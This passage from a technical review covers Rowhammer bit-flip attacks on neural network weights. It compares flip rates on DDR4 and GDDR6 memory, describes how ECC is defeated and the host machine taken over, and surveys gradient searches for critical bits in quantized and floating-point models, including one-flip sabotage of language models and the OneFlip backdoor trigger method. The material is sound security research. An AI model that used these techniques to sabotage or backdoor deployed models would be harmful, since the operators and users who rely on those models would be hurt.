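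These results cover models that a CPU runs from main memory, as in the attack by Li and colleagues. Most large models run on GPUs, with their weights stored in the card's own memory. *GPUHammer* (2025) was the first to show Rowhammer flips in the memory of an NVIDIA card. It found eight flips across four banks (separately addressed sections) of an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6. These flips were enough to lower the accuracy of machine-learning models. The same tests produced no flips on an RTX 3080 laptop card or an A100 data-centre card.

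GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach followed in 2026, producing more flips and using them to attack the GPU's page tables, which record the physical memory that each program's addresses refer to. In GPUThor, published in August 2026, Lin and colleagues then hammered the target's neighbours more than six times as intensively as *GPUHammer* had and obtained thousands of times as many flips. The table gives the counts from the GPUThor paper and the DDR4 measurement by Abumandour and colleagues, with all rates also converted to flippable bits per million.

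| Attack | Year | Memory and device | Flips per GiB | Flippable bits per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacksmith | 2022 | DDR4, highest count | 550,000 | 64 |
| CoarseHammer (Abumandour and colleagues) | 2026 | DDR4, Intel server | 321,000 | 37 |
| *GPUHammer* | 2025 | GDDR6, RTX A6000 | 16 | 0.002 |
| GPUBreach | 2026 | GDDR6, RTX A6000 | 45 | 0.005 |
| GDDRHammer | 2026 | GDDR6, RTX A6000 | 758 | 0.09 |
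| GPUThor | 2026 | GDDR6, RTX A6000 | 114,000 | 13 |
| GPUThor | 2026 | GDDR6, RTX A5000 | 378,000 | 44 |

The lowest rate in the DDR4 calculation, 0.01 per million, would be about 86 flips per GiB. In 2025, GPUs appeared to have an even lower rate. A year later, an improved attack produced more than a thousand times that rate on the same model of card. A low flip count therefore reflects the limits of the best attack so far as much as the memory's resistance to flips.

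The formula for 4 KiB slots does not apply directly to GPU rates, because GPUs can also map memory in 2 MB pages. With pages that large, one GiB has only 512 slots, and even at the A5000's rate the chance of finding a flip at an exact bit position is about 2%, unless the attacker can shift the data within its page. The larger page size hardly affects an attacker who can use any top exponent bit, since a 2 MB page holds half a million of them in FP32.

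### Getting past error correction

Li and colleagues did not test memory with ECC, which is common on servers. ECC can be defeated, as ECCploit showed on DDR3 memory in 2019 and ECC.fail showed on DDR4 servers in 2025. Both attacks rely on causing several bit flips that together exceed what the code can handle.

NVIDIA's main recommendation for GPUs was to enable ECC. Its July 2025 security notice, quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), pointed to the researchers' finding that "enabling System-Level ECC mitigates the Rowhammer problem". This was correct at the time, because all eight flips in *GPUHammer* were single-bit errors, which ECC repairs.

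On the A6000, ECC protects each 16 bytes of data with one check byte, again enough to repair one flip and detect two. Three flips can match the pattern of a different single error, in which case the hardware flips a fourth bit that was correct and the program continues with corrupted data. Lin and colleagues hammered four banks on each of four card models with ECC off and found 387 places with two flips in the same 16 bytes and two places with three. They then hammered four banks on the A6000 with ECC on, which produced 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption.

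Lin and colleagues tested the attack against ECC only on the A6000, which they had in their own laboratory. The other cards belonged to a cloud provider that left ECC off and did not let customers enable it. Operators may leave ECC off because it takes 6.25% of the memory on these cards and can slow programs by up to 10%. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* overstates the result by crediting the attack with defeating ECC on all four models.

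ECC still removes most of the opportunity to attack the weights themselves. Four banks of the A6000 produced 57,247 flips with ECC off. With ECC on, they produced only one corruption that left the program running. That corruption changes four bits, at positions determined by the chip, in a group of 16 bytes, which holds four FP32 weights or eight BF16 weights. It might wreck a floating-point model if one of the four is a top exponent bit. An attacker who needs to flip a particular bit of a particular weight has practically no chance of doing so this way.

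The 94 uncorrectable errors are less useful for attacking weights. The GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after it detects such an error, then stops every program on the card. Reloading the model restores its weights. An attacker can still use these errors for denial of service, which works equally well against any number format. Lin and colleagues caused about one such failure per hour. They estimate that the machine would be out of service 22.7% of the time if each failure took 0.3 hours to repair.

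The team told NVIDIA about GPUThor on 29 April 2026 and also informed Google, Microsoft and Amazon. NVIDIA published a new security notice in August, on the 21st according to The Next Web. OSG (2026), a consortium for research computing, passed the notice on to its members and advised them to enable both ECC and the IOMMU, hardware that restricts which parts of main memory a device can reach. The flaw has no CVE, the usual identifier for a specific vulnerability, and OSG notes that Rowhammer is a general class of attack not limited to NVIDIA. According to The Hacker News, the researchers also advise operators not to share GPUs between customers and to monitor corrected-error counts.

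### High-bandwidth memory

Data-centre accelerators mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips next to the processor. None of the GPU attacks above has flipped a bit in HBM. *GPUHammer* found no bit flips on an A100 with HBM2e, and GPUThor failed on every HBM card that Lin and colleagues tried, as well as on cards with GDDR6X and newer cards with GDDR6. After the attacks earlier in 2026, HotHardware's *NVIDIA GPU Security Flaw* judged that cards with GDDR6X and GDDR7 seemed safe.

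Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues (2023) induced bit flips in an HBM2 chip in the laboratory, as reported in *An Experimental Analysis of RowHammer in HBM2 DRAM Chips*. Error rates differed by up to 79% between parts of the stack, and bits in rows at the end of a bank flipped much less often than others. The chip also had undisclosed Rowhammer defences, triggered by regular refresh commands. A working accelerator sends those commands continually, which may be why software attacks on HBM have failed so far.

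GDDR6 is a reason for caution, because its defence also held almost completely until Lin and colleagues worked out how often it acted. HBM3 and GDDR7 add error correction inside the chip. Data-centre cards from the A100 onwards can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that caused it, which would weaken the denial-of-service attack. Lin and colleagues expect that neither protection would stop an attacker who can produce three flips close together, but they have not shown such flips in HBM.

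Researchers have so far demonstrated bit flips on desktop computers, servers that run models from main memory, and workstation cards with GDDR6. Small FP32 classifiers could plausibly run on any of these. The leading open language models, whose weights are mostly in FP8 or FP4, usually need accelerators with HBM, on which flips have not yet been demonstrated. In this respect, the argument applies much better to the small classifiers that Li and colleagues attacked than to the best-known AI systems.

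### Control of the whole machine

The most serious GPU attacks first flip a bit in a page table, rather than in the weights, so that the attacker's program can read and write memory that belongs to others. Schneier (2026) reports in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that two of the attacks from spring 2026 extended this access from the GPU to the computer's main memory, which gave the attacker full control of the host. Both attacks required the IOMMU to be off, which he describes as the default. GPUBreach then succeeded with the IOMMU on.

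Using GPUThor with ECC off, Lin and colleagues gained control of the host in 0.6 to 1.2 minutes on each of the four card models, including the search for a usable flip. The same exploit took almost 22 hours on the A6000 with the hammering method from *GPUHammer*. With ECC on, they needed about four days to find suitable flips, and the attack then took less than two minutes. The one silent corruption gave them control even with the IOMMU on. Because 10 milliseconds is long enough to change the host's permissions, 26 of the 94 uncorrectable errors were also usable, but only with the IOMMU off.

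An attacker with this access can write any value into any weight. The limits on how far a flip can move an INT4 or INT8 weight no longer apply, because the attacker can replace the whole code, or a million codes and their scales. Page-table entries do not depend on the model the card is running, so quantizing the model does not make the original flip less likely. This kind of attack gives the strongest support for the premise that attackers can produce flips, but it gives no reason to prefer one number format to another.

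An attacker may also reach the weights without any memory fault. In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium showed that altered weights could change a chatbot's answers. It worked with NVIDIA on the demonstration, according to Eclypsium's own account, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026). *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes two cases. In one, the researchers remotely changed weights to raise the model's estimate of the probability that China would invade Taiwan. In the other, a tampered model told a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium said the attack would take less than a minute and users would notice nothing.

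The evidence points to misused permissions, not Rowhammer, although press coverage described this as a hardware attack. Eclypsium's report, as quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), attributes the change to "a sufficiently privileged component" that acts after the normal checks on the model have finished. Such a component can simply write to the memory. 何 does not mention flipped cells either.

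NVIDIA's reply also fits that reading. According to 何, a company spokesperson said that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route. Such protections can stop a component from writing where it has no permission, but they would not stop Rowhammer, which changes cells in rows that the attacker never writes to.

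## Accuracy lost to random and chosen flips

A flipped bit may ruin a model or have no visible effect, depending on the number format, which bit flips and how the rest of the network responds. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) measured the effect in 19 image classifiers with FP32 weights by flipping one bit at a time and testing the model after each flip. They counted a weight as vulnerable if at least one of its bits, when flipped alone, lowered the model's accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value.

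### Single random flips in image classifiers

The team tested every bit of every weight in eight small classifiers of handwritten digits. Testing one of the larger models this way would have taken about 942 days, so for the larger models they tested only the exponent bits, or only the top exponent bit in samples of 20,000 weights.

In 18 of the 19 models, between 40% and 51% of the weights were vulnerable. The share is about half because most of these networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces any negative sum with zero. When a flip makes a positive weight enormous, the result dominates the layers that follow, but an enormous negative weight usually produces a negative sum, which ReLU replaces with zero. In a model whose function lets negative values through, 99% of the weights were vulnerable.

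Few of the 32 bits in a vulnerable weight are dangerous. In LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, Hong's team found 28,902 damaging flips in 28,879 vulnerable weights, so nearly every vulnerable weight had exactly one damaging bit. Every damaging flip changed a 0 to a 1, and most were in the top exponent bit, as expected from the number format. LeNet-5 has almost two million bits, so about 1.5% of random flips would damage it.

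An attacker who cannot choose which bits to flip therefore needs many flips or some luck. Hong and colleagues simulated such an attacker using a database of real Rowhammer flips from 12 memory setups. The target was VGG16, a large classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection. For each setup, they ran 25 attacks of up to 300 hammering attempts, with flips landing anywhere in the memory of the program running the model. On average, 15.6 of the 25 attacks reduced the model's accuracy by more than a tenth.

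The number of successes ranged from 24 with the memory most prone to flips to one with the memory least prone to them. In that one success, a single flip removed over 99.9% of the model's accuracy. The weights fill most of the victim program's memory, so the program crashed in only 6 of the 300 runs. The simulation assumes that the attacker can keep flips out of other programs' memory, which makes the attack look somewhat easier than it would be in practice.

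The team also tested every bit of an 8-bit version of LeNet-5 and found no vulnerable weights, compared with 49% in FP32. In a binary version, where most weights are either −1 or 1, 1% were vulnerable. More than 90% of those were in the first and last layers, and the first layer was not binary. The 8-bit result comes from one small network on an easy task, and a weight would not have counted as vulnerable if a flip removed 9% of the accuracy.

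### Rising error rates

Bacellar and colleagues flipped every stored bit with the same small probability, which they raised step by step. They tested FP32, FP16, FP8, INT8, INT4, INT2 and binary versions of a small network with one hidden layer of 256 units on image classification, spoken command recognition and anomaly detection. They ran about 100 random trials at each error rate.

The accuracy of the FP32 and FP16 versions fell sharply at around one flip per 100,000 bits, or 10⁻⁵. The integer versions tolerated considerably higher flip rates. The binary version stayed usable up to about 10⁻³, a rate at which FP32 and FP16 had lost around 62 points of accuracy on average.

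The number of top exponent bits explains the error rate at which accuracy begins to collapse. For digit images of 28 by 28 pixels, the network has about 204,000 weights, each with one top exponent bit in both FP32 and FP16. At an error rate of 10⁻⁵, about two of these bits flip on average. If about half of the weights are vulnerable, as in Hong's classifiers, one of those two flips does serious damage on average.

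The threshold of 10⁻⁵ is therefore specific to this small network and does not hold for the floating-point format in general. A floating-point model with a billion weights would average 10,000 flips of top exponent bits at the same rate, and one at a rate of 10⁻⁹.

Tests of wider and narrower networks fit this explanation. At a flip rate of 10⁻⁵, a network with 1,024 hidden units lost nearly 40% accuracy on digits, while one with 64 units lost hardly any. Bacellar and colleagues attribute the difference to errors that add up across the many inputs of a wide layer. But the wide network also has 16 times as many top exponent bits, so about eight flip on average, compared with 0.5 in the narrow one. The result also suggests that the 256-unit network only begins to collapse at 10⁻⁵, since a network four times as wide still kept much of its accuracy at that rate. The paper, however, describes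 the 256-unit network's accuracy as already random there.

Such rates are far above what working memory produces by itself, but an attacker could approach them. On the DDR4 server described earlier, about 37 in every million cells could be flipped. Roughly half of those would already hold the value they flip to, so hammering all of them would give an error rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

Quantization not only limits how far a flip can move a weight but also leaves fewer bits to flip. At the same flip rate, an INT4 model receives an eighth as many flips as its FP32 original. Even so, every numeric format fails once enough bits flip. In a harsher test on convolutional networks, the FP32, FP16 and FP8 versions were no more accurate than random guessing once 1% of their bits had flipped, and the binary version reached that point at a slightly higher rate. Networks built from lookup tables instead of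 numeric weights lost only 2% accuracy with 10% of their bits flipped.

### Why studies rank the formats differently

Two other studies from 2026 rank BF16 and FP16 in opposite orders. *Not All Errors Are Equal* found BF16 more fragile than FP16. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues found FP16 worse than BF16, and FP8 best of all. The studies differ in the kind of fault, where it occurs and what they measure.

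| Study | Fault | Place | Measure | Most to least robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacellar and colleagues | every bit flips with a fixed probability | stored weights | accuracy | binary, then integers, then FP16 and FP32 |
| *Not All Errors Are Equal* | one temporary flip per test | activations in a running language model | accuracy | integers, FP16, FP32, BF16 |
| Tyagi and colleagues | permanent defect in one GPU | activations and gradients during training | quality of the finished model | FP8, BF16, FP16 |

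*Not All Errors Are Equal* covers flips in stored weights, but its ranking of formats comes from a section on activations. Activations are short-lived, unlike stored weights, so the ranking is only indirect evidence about memory attacks. The paper does not give an accuracy figure for each format.

Its FP16 results are more informative, because they show that practically all of the average loss comes from one bit position, the top exponent bit. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini scored 84.0% without faults and 62.8% when the flip hit that bit. Flips at the other 15 positions gave scores both above and below the fault-free one. A random flip hits the top exponent bit one time in 16, which should lower the average score by 1.3 points. The measured loss for random flips was also 1.3 points.

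The same study found that mixture-of-experts models tolerate random weight flips better than dense models, because many flips land in experts that the current input does not use. On a science test, a random weight flip during prompt processing lowered the score of a dense Phi model by 1.4 points and that of its mixture-of-experts counterpart by 0.7. This tolerance helps the largest open models, whatever their number format.

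Tyagi and colleagues studied training, not deployment. They trained two small GPT-2 language models from scratch 7,664 times, each time on 16 GPUs, one of which behaved as if it had a permanent defect. To make the errors realistic, they simulated defects in the circuit design of NVIDIA's H100 chip and replayed the resulting error patterns in the training software. The finished models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, varied most in FP16 and least in FP8.

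That ranking leaves out the runs that crashed, and FP8 runs crashed most often. The table shows the outcomes for the smaller model, with the last column found by subtraction.

| Format | Crashed | Finished, perplexity changed by over 1% | Finished, no clear change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 16.7% | 11.0% | 72.3% |
| BF16 | 26.9% | 6.3% | 66.8% |
| FP8 | 41.9% | 0.5% | 57.6% |

FP16 has the highest share of runs that finished undamaged and FP8 the lowest, the reverse of the published ranking. Which ranking matters depends on which failure the developer most wants to avoid. A crash is disruptive but obvious, whereas a developer may unknowingly deploy a model that finishes with hidden damage.

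The difference between FP16 and BF16 may arise because errors in BF16 are often so large that the computation breaks down, while errors in FP16 more often stay finite and enter the model. The crash rates are consistent with this. Tyagi and colleagues instead argue that BF16's wider exponent reduces the worst effect of a flipped bit, which is less likely because flipping the top exponent bit changes a BF16 value by a far larger factor than an FP16 value.

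Faults in the weight gradients did little harm during training, because the software averages those gradients across all 16 GPUs and smooths them over many steps. A deployed model has no similar way to correct a weight that flips in memory. Bacellar and colleagues' experiment is the most relevant of the three to stored weights, although it used the smallest networks.

Comparing flip counts from different attacks can misleadingly suggest that quantized models are more fragile than full-precision ones. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025), a paper on locating flipped bits in language models, reviews several such attacks. One needed only three flips to ruin an 8-bit Llama, while another replaced whole blocks of 128 weights in a 32-bit GPT-2, over as many as nine rounds. But the GPT-2 attack altered the addresses of memory pages, not the bits of the weights. The Llama result does not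 contradict the finding that quantized models tolerate random flips, because that attack used chosen ones.

### Searching for the damaging bits

In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) presented the first search for damaging bits in quantized networks. They held that an attacker can ruin a floating-point model without a search, by flipping the top exponent bit of any weight. In their simulation, one such flip disabled a floating-point ResNet-18. "Any weight" is an overstatement if only about half of the weights are vulnerable, as Hong's team found, but an attacker who picks weights at random would still usually succeed within two or three flips.

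Random bit flips do far less damage to an 8-bit model than to an FP32 model. In an 8-bit ResNet-18, 100 random flips lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 0.6 points. If 1.5% of random flips in an FP32 model would each remove more than a tenth of its accuracy, 100 flips have a 78% chance of including at least one that does.

Rakin and colleagues therefore looked for the few bits in a quantized model that matter most. Their search uses gradients, which measure how much a model's error would change if a given weight changed slightly, to increase the error rather than reduce it as training does. Multiplying a weight's gradient by the distance a flip would move that weight gives a rough estimate of the harm, which is highest for high-value bits in sensitive weights. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and some flips are large, so the search also tests promising candidates on a copy of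 the model. After each flip, it looks for the next one in the altered model.

The attacker needs the exact weights and one or two hundred sample inputs. The search doesn't require the training data or the correct labels, because it uses the undamaged model's answers as its reference.

With this method, a median of 13 flips among the 93.5 million weight bits of the 8-bit ResNet-18 reduced its ImageNet accuracy from 69.5% to below 0.2%, where guessing among 1,000 classes would score 0.1%. A hundred random flips had almost no effect on the same model. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 each took 11 chosen flips, and AlexNet, an older design, took 17.

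Using fewer bits per weight did not make the attack harder. Rakin and colleagues repeated it on four networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, flipping bits until accuracy fell below 11%. The table gives the median number of flips over five trials.

| Network | 8-bit weights | 6-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 10 | 11 | 7 |
| ResNet-32 | 12 | 12 | 14 |
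| ResNet-44 | 11 | 15 | 15 |
| ResNet-56 | 18 | 17 | 21 |

The four-bit versions needed slightly more flips in three of the networks and fewer in the fourth. These differences mean little with only five trials each, especially since one trial on the four-bit ResNet-44 took 50 flips and the other four trials took 14 to 16. The lack of a clear trend is consistent with the earlier calculation that a flip moves an INT4 weight at least as far as an INT8 weight, relative to the largest weight in the group.

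The position of a flip in the network can matter more than the bit width. In VGG16, 20 chosen flips in the first layer brought CIFAR-10 accuracy down to chance, while 20 in the last layer left it at 85%. This is because an early error has more layers in which to grow. In ResNets, however, the chosen flips were spread fairly evenly across the layers.

### Chosen flips in real memory

The 2019 search assumed that the attacker could flip any bit, whereas *DeepHammer* searched only the bits that could be flipped in a particular machine's memory. The researchers then flipped the selected bits with Rowhammer on a desktop computer with DDR3 memory. Across 12 combinations of 8-bit model and dataset, 2 to 24 flips reduced accuracy to near or below chance.

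The number of flips needed varied widely between models. MobileNet-V2's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 72% to 0.2% after two flips, and the accuracy of a spoken-command recognizer fell from 96% to 3% after five. The ResNets needed the most, at 21 to 24 flips each. Every attack took less than ten minutes once the attacker knew which memory cells could flip, but finding those cells took about five hours per memory bank.

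Attacking ResNet-18 took 24 flips here and 13 in the 2019 simulation. The limits of real memory may explain part of the difference, but probably not all. For ResNet-20, the *DeepHammer* search needed 21 flips within those limits and still needed 20 when it could use any bit. Rakin and colleagues had needed a median of 10 for a network of the same design, so the trained models or the details of the search must also have mattered.

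Attackers of an 8-bit model also have to avoid flipping bits outside the chosen set. *DeepHammer* found that such flips partly undid the loss of accuracy. Stray flips are more likely to help the attacker in a floating-point model, because any of them may hit a top exponent bit. All the damaging flips that Hong's team recorded in FP32 went from 0 to 1, while over 70% of the chosen flips in the 8-bit models went from 1 to 0. In two's complement, clearing the top bit of a small negative weight turns it into a large positive one.

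Having fewer flippable memory cells made the attack harder, but not always impossible. The machine's memory had about 600,000 flippable cells. With only 1% of them available to the search, the attack still succeeded against three of four CIFAR-10 models and reduced ResNet-20's accuracy to 16%. At 0.1%, it failed against ResNet-20 and fell short of its target for VGG-16. ResNet-20 has only 270,000 eight-bit weights, which fill about 66 pages of memory, so the attacker had few bits to choose from.

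Larger models have many alternative sets of bits that an attacker can flip. The team ran the search on VGG-16 ten times, each time excluding the bits found in earlier rounds. The attack was about as effective in later rounds as in the first.

*GPUHammer* (2025) showed on a graphics card that one bit flip in the exponent of an FP16 weight could reduce an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from about 80% to below 1%. The eight flips found on that card would have been too few to attack the 8-bit ResNets, which required 11 or more flips at specific bits. Since GPUThor, defenders of quantized models can no longer rely on attackers having too few flips.

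### One chosen flip in a language model

A single chosen flip has turned out to be more likely to matter in a language model than in ResNet-18, even though language models have hundreds of times as many weights. Karamat and colleagues cite an attack called GenBFA in which three flips reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit Llama 3 8B Instruct from 67.3% to zero.

In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) then reduced the number of flips to one. Their search also multiplies each weight's gradient by the distance a flip would move the weight. Like TFL, the team's later attack, it rejects flips that take a weight outside its layer's normal range, because such weights are easy to spot and may cause a numerical error that stops the program. The search takes tens of minutes for a current model.

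The team attacked seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, in BF16 and INT8. They called a bit critical if flipping it alone pushed accuracy below chance, which is 25% on MMLU's four-option questions. The table gives the number of critical bits they found on MMLU. The last column includes the biases and normalization weights that the quantization software leaves in 16 bits.

| Model | BF16 | INT8 codes only | INT8 model with its 16-bit tensors |
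|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53 | 2 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 15 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38 | 2 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52 | 2 | 4 |
| Gemma3-12B | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 2 | 2 |

Quantization reduced the number of critical bits in Qwen3-4B from 15 to 3 on one test, but not on SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative. On SST-2, the BF16 and INT8 versions each had 15. On MMLU, the INT8 versions of Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma3-12B had at least as many critical bits as the BF16 originals.

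The integer codes were harder to attack. When Guo and colleagues limited the search to them, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 combinations of model and test, and the others took three, five and seven flips. Much of the remaining weakness of these INT8 models therefore lies in the few unquantized tensors.

Most of the attacked models scored zero on MMLU, which is worse than guessing, probably because they had stopped giving answers in the required form. A user would notice this failure quickly, even though the flipped weight looks normal.

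BF16 is more vulnerable than the table shows. The search tested only its 100 best candidates, so any of these models may have more critical bits than it found. In BF16, the rule about normal ranges also excludes the top exponent bit of nearly every weight. An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed has billions of these bits to choose from, and many of them would probably ruin the model if flipped. INT8 has no comparable set of excluded bits, because a flip can hardly take a code beyond the range of its group.

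Flip counts also depend on how well an attack searches for damaging bits. Guo and colleagues describe GenBFA as needing 3 to 10 flips for an 8-bit language model, and their own method usually needed one. A high count for a quantized model may only mean that nobody has searched it well yet.

### What an attacker has to pay

The evidence clearly favours integer weights against hardware faults and attackers who cannot choose which bits to flip. The main exceptions are flips in the scales or in tensors left in wide formats.

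Quantization makes attacks with chosen flips harder. An attacker can wreck a floating-point model with a flippable memory cell that lines up with a top exponent bit, without knowing the weights or searching for which bits to flip. In Hong's simulation, an attacker who could place memory pages had to hammer a median of 64 rows to find such a cell, which would take about 13 seconds. Wrecking a model through its integer codes requires the exact weights, some sample inputs, minutes of computing and one or more flips at exact positions. Open models have public weights, so the main difficulty in attacking them this way is hitting the right bits.

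How much quantization hinders an attacker depends on the memory. The earlier formula for finding a suitable cell in 1 GiB of main memory also applies to Qwen3-4B if the model's critical bits sit at different positions on their pages. At 0.01 flippable bits per million, the chance is 0.8% for the 3 critical bits of the INT8 version and 3.9% for the 15 of the BF16 version, compared with the earlier 99.5% for an attacker who would accept any top exponent bit on a BF16 page. At the DDR4 server's 37 per million, all three chances exceed 99%. Quantization therefore makes sabotage much harder on memory with few flippable cells, but on memory like that server's, an attacker who has the weights would almost certainly find a usable bit in either format.

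## Backdoors and other planted behaviour from a few chosen flips

Sabotage only requires a bit flip that does enough damage. A backdoor must also keep the model's answers to ordinary inputs unchanged, because reloading the model removes the flip, and an operator who sees a classifier drop from 80% accuracy to 1% will probably reload it soon.

Flipping the top exponent bit easily wrecks a floating-point model, but it can't be used to plant a backdoor because it spoils the model's answers whether or not the trigger is present. Whether a format allows weight changes of the right size therefore matters more than how large a change it allows.

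### Earlier attacks on 8-bit models

The team that developed the 2019 search for damaging bits also built TBT (2020), the first attack to plant a backdoor in a deployed model by flipping bits. According to *ROBBIN*, TBT needs 84 flips in an 8-bit ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, and ProFlip, published a year later, needs 12. HPT, the attack in *Hardly Perceptible Trojan Attack against Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2022), uses triggers that people are less likely to notice. Li and colleagues say HPT needs around ten flips.

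Even 12 flips can be too many, because flips on the same 4 KiB page must all come from one memory slot with flippable cells at exactly the right positions. On the DDR4 server described earlier, about 19 cells per million flip in any given direction. One GiB of that memory contains about five suitable slots for a single exact bit, but the chance that it contains one for two exact bits on the same page is about one in 11,000. Dong and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the best tools of the time could flip only one bit per page, and that this made TBT and most other bit-flip attacks infeasible.

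Dong and colleagues reduced the number of flips needed to about one by letting the attacker control training. Their attack, TBA, prepares two quantized models that differ in as few bits as possible. The attacker publishes the first, which behaves normally on every input, including one image chosen in advance, such as a particular picture of a stop sign. After a victim deploys it, a single flip usually turns it into the second model, which misclassifies that image and otherwise works as before.

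TBA has no trigger, so the attacker never has to alter an input, but the flip affects only the chosen image. The attack requires either an insider on the development team or a victim who downloads the prepared model from a public collection. TBA therefore did not show whether one flip could plant a backdoor in a model that somebody else had trained honestly.

### How one flip plants a backdoor in FP32

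Li and colleagues showed that it could with an attack called OneFlip, which changes one weight in the last layer of an image classifier. That layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the preceding neurons' outputs, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. Each weight connects one neuron to one class, so changing it affects only that class's score.

In the paper's illustration, a weight of 0.75 connects a neuron to the attacker's target class. The neuron's output on ordinary images is 0.1, so it adds 0.075 to that class's score. A bit flip raises the weight to 1.5 and the contribution to 0.15, which is too small a change to alter many answers. The trigger is a faint pattern blended into the image that raises the neuron's output to 10. The neuron then adds 1.5 × 10 = 15 to the score, which is usually enough to make the network choose the target class.

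The trigger also raises the neuron's contribution to all the other classes, which is why the changed weight has to exceed 1. Weights in trained networks mostly lie between −1 and 1, so a weight above 1 makes the neuron contribute more to the attacker's class than to any other. For example, if the trigger raises the neuron's output by 10, a weight of 0.3 adds 3 points to another class's score, and a changed weight of 1.5 adds 15 points to the score of the attacker's class.

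The weight must not become too large either. The team set each last-layer weight of a CIFAR-10 classifier in turn to 1, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 and measured accuracy on ordinary images. Many weights could take values from 1 to 30 with almost no loss of accuracy, but noticeably fewer could take 40.

A weight of 10 or 20 would suit the attacker best, because a weaker trigger would then be enough. But flipping one bit in a weight of ordinary size either makes it far too large or leaves it below 2, so the attacker has to settle for a value between 1 and 2 and compensate with a stronger trigger.

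One flip moves a weight into that range if the weight's exponent field differs from 01111111 in only one of the lower bits. Such weights include those between 0.5 and 1, which the flip doubles, and those between 0.0625 and 0.125, which it multiplies by 16. In an example from the artifact that Li and colleagues published with their code, one flip changed a weight from 0.107 to 1.71. The model's accuracy on clean images fell from 86.43% to 86.40%, and the model gave the attacker's label to every test image with the trigger.

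Suitable weights are common. In the CIFAR-10 model, 789 of the 5,120 last-layer weights, or 15%, are positive and have the right exponent. In the largest model tested, the share is 7.5%. Every class in every model has at least 27 suitable weights, so the attacker can choose any class as the target.

This choice makes it easier to find a usable memory cell. On memory with only 0.01 flippable bits per million, the chance that 1 GiB contains a cell for one exact bit in the right direction is 0.13%. The CIFAR-10 class with the fewest suitable weights has 69, which raises the chance to about 9%. An attacker who accepts any class has 789 candidate weights and a chance of about 60%. The 9% and 60% figures are upper limits, because some of these weights harm accuracy or work poorly with a trigger.

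### Results on four datasets

Li and colleagues gave the attacker the model's weights and 1,024 clean images. They tested OneFlip on four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and ImageNet. The ImageNet model, ViT-B-16, is a vision transformer, which classifies images using an architecture borrowed from language models. The table gives OneFlip's averages over five trials with all classes as targets. The last two columns give the number of flips TBT and TBA needed after the team adapted them from 8-bit weights to FP32.

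| Dataset and model | Accuracy before | Points lost | Attack success rate on triggered images | TBT flips | TBA flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.45% | 0.01 | 99.96% | 2,051 | 5,219 |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 90.85% | 0.16 | 99.35% | 2,116 | 5,723 |
| CIFAR-100, PreAct-ResNet-18 | 74.96% | 0.05 | 99.93% | 2,088 | 5,385 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B-16 | 81.07% | 0.003 | 99.33% | 2,072 | 8,254 |

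On average, 99.6% of the images with a trigger received the attacker's label, and accuracy on clean images fell by 0.06 points. The attack worked equally well on more accurate models. For instance, it succeeded 99.9% of the time on a CIFAR-10 network with 94.5% accuracy.

These averages cover only weights that had passed a selection. The software discards any flip that lowers accuracy on the attacker's own images by more than 0.1 points, and any combination of weight and trigger that fails on even one of those images. A careful attacker can therefore expect these results, but a suitable weight picked at random might do worse.

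The attack needs both the flip and the trigger. With the trigger but no flip, between 0.7% and 14% of images received the attacker's label. With the flip but no trigger, between 0.1% and 10% did, about the rate expected by chance. Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who cannot alter the memory and searches for a single pattern that misleads the intact model on as many images as possible. These patterns succeeded on 29% to 56% of images.

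The preparation took 24 minutes for the CIFAR-10 model and three days for the ImageNet model, on NVIDIA H100 processors. The attacker does most of this work before accessing the victim's machine.

Li and colleagues attribute the high flip counts for TBT and TBA to the much larger number of bits in FP32 models, which makes searching harder. OneFlip needed only one flip in the same models, so the high counts don't mean that FP32 resists backdoors. Another attack, DeepVenom, needed 21 to 39 flips to plant backdoors in FP32 models during fine-tuning. A search designed for integer codes evidently works badly on floating-point weights. Earlier work may therefore have concentrated on quantized models more because of the available search methods than because integers are especially vulnerable.

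### Retraining and practical risk

An operator who retrains a model changes its weights, so the attacker no longer knows them exactly. Li and colleagues trained each model for five more epochs, or passes through the training data, and then repeated the attack with the weights and triggers chosen before retraining. They also let the attacker try the other lower exponent bits of each chosen weight. The triggers themselves still worked on the retrained models, raising the neurons' outputs almost as much as before on the three smaller datasets.

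The average success rate fell to 13% on CIFAR-10, 5% on GTSRB, 2% on ImageNet and 1% on CIFAR-100, close to the trigger's success rate without any flip. But the best combination of weight and trigger still reached about 99% or more on every dataset.

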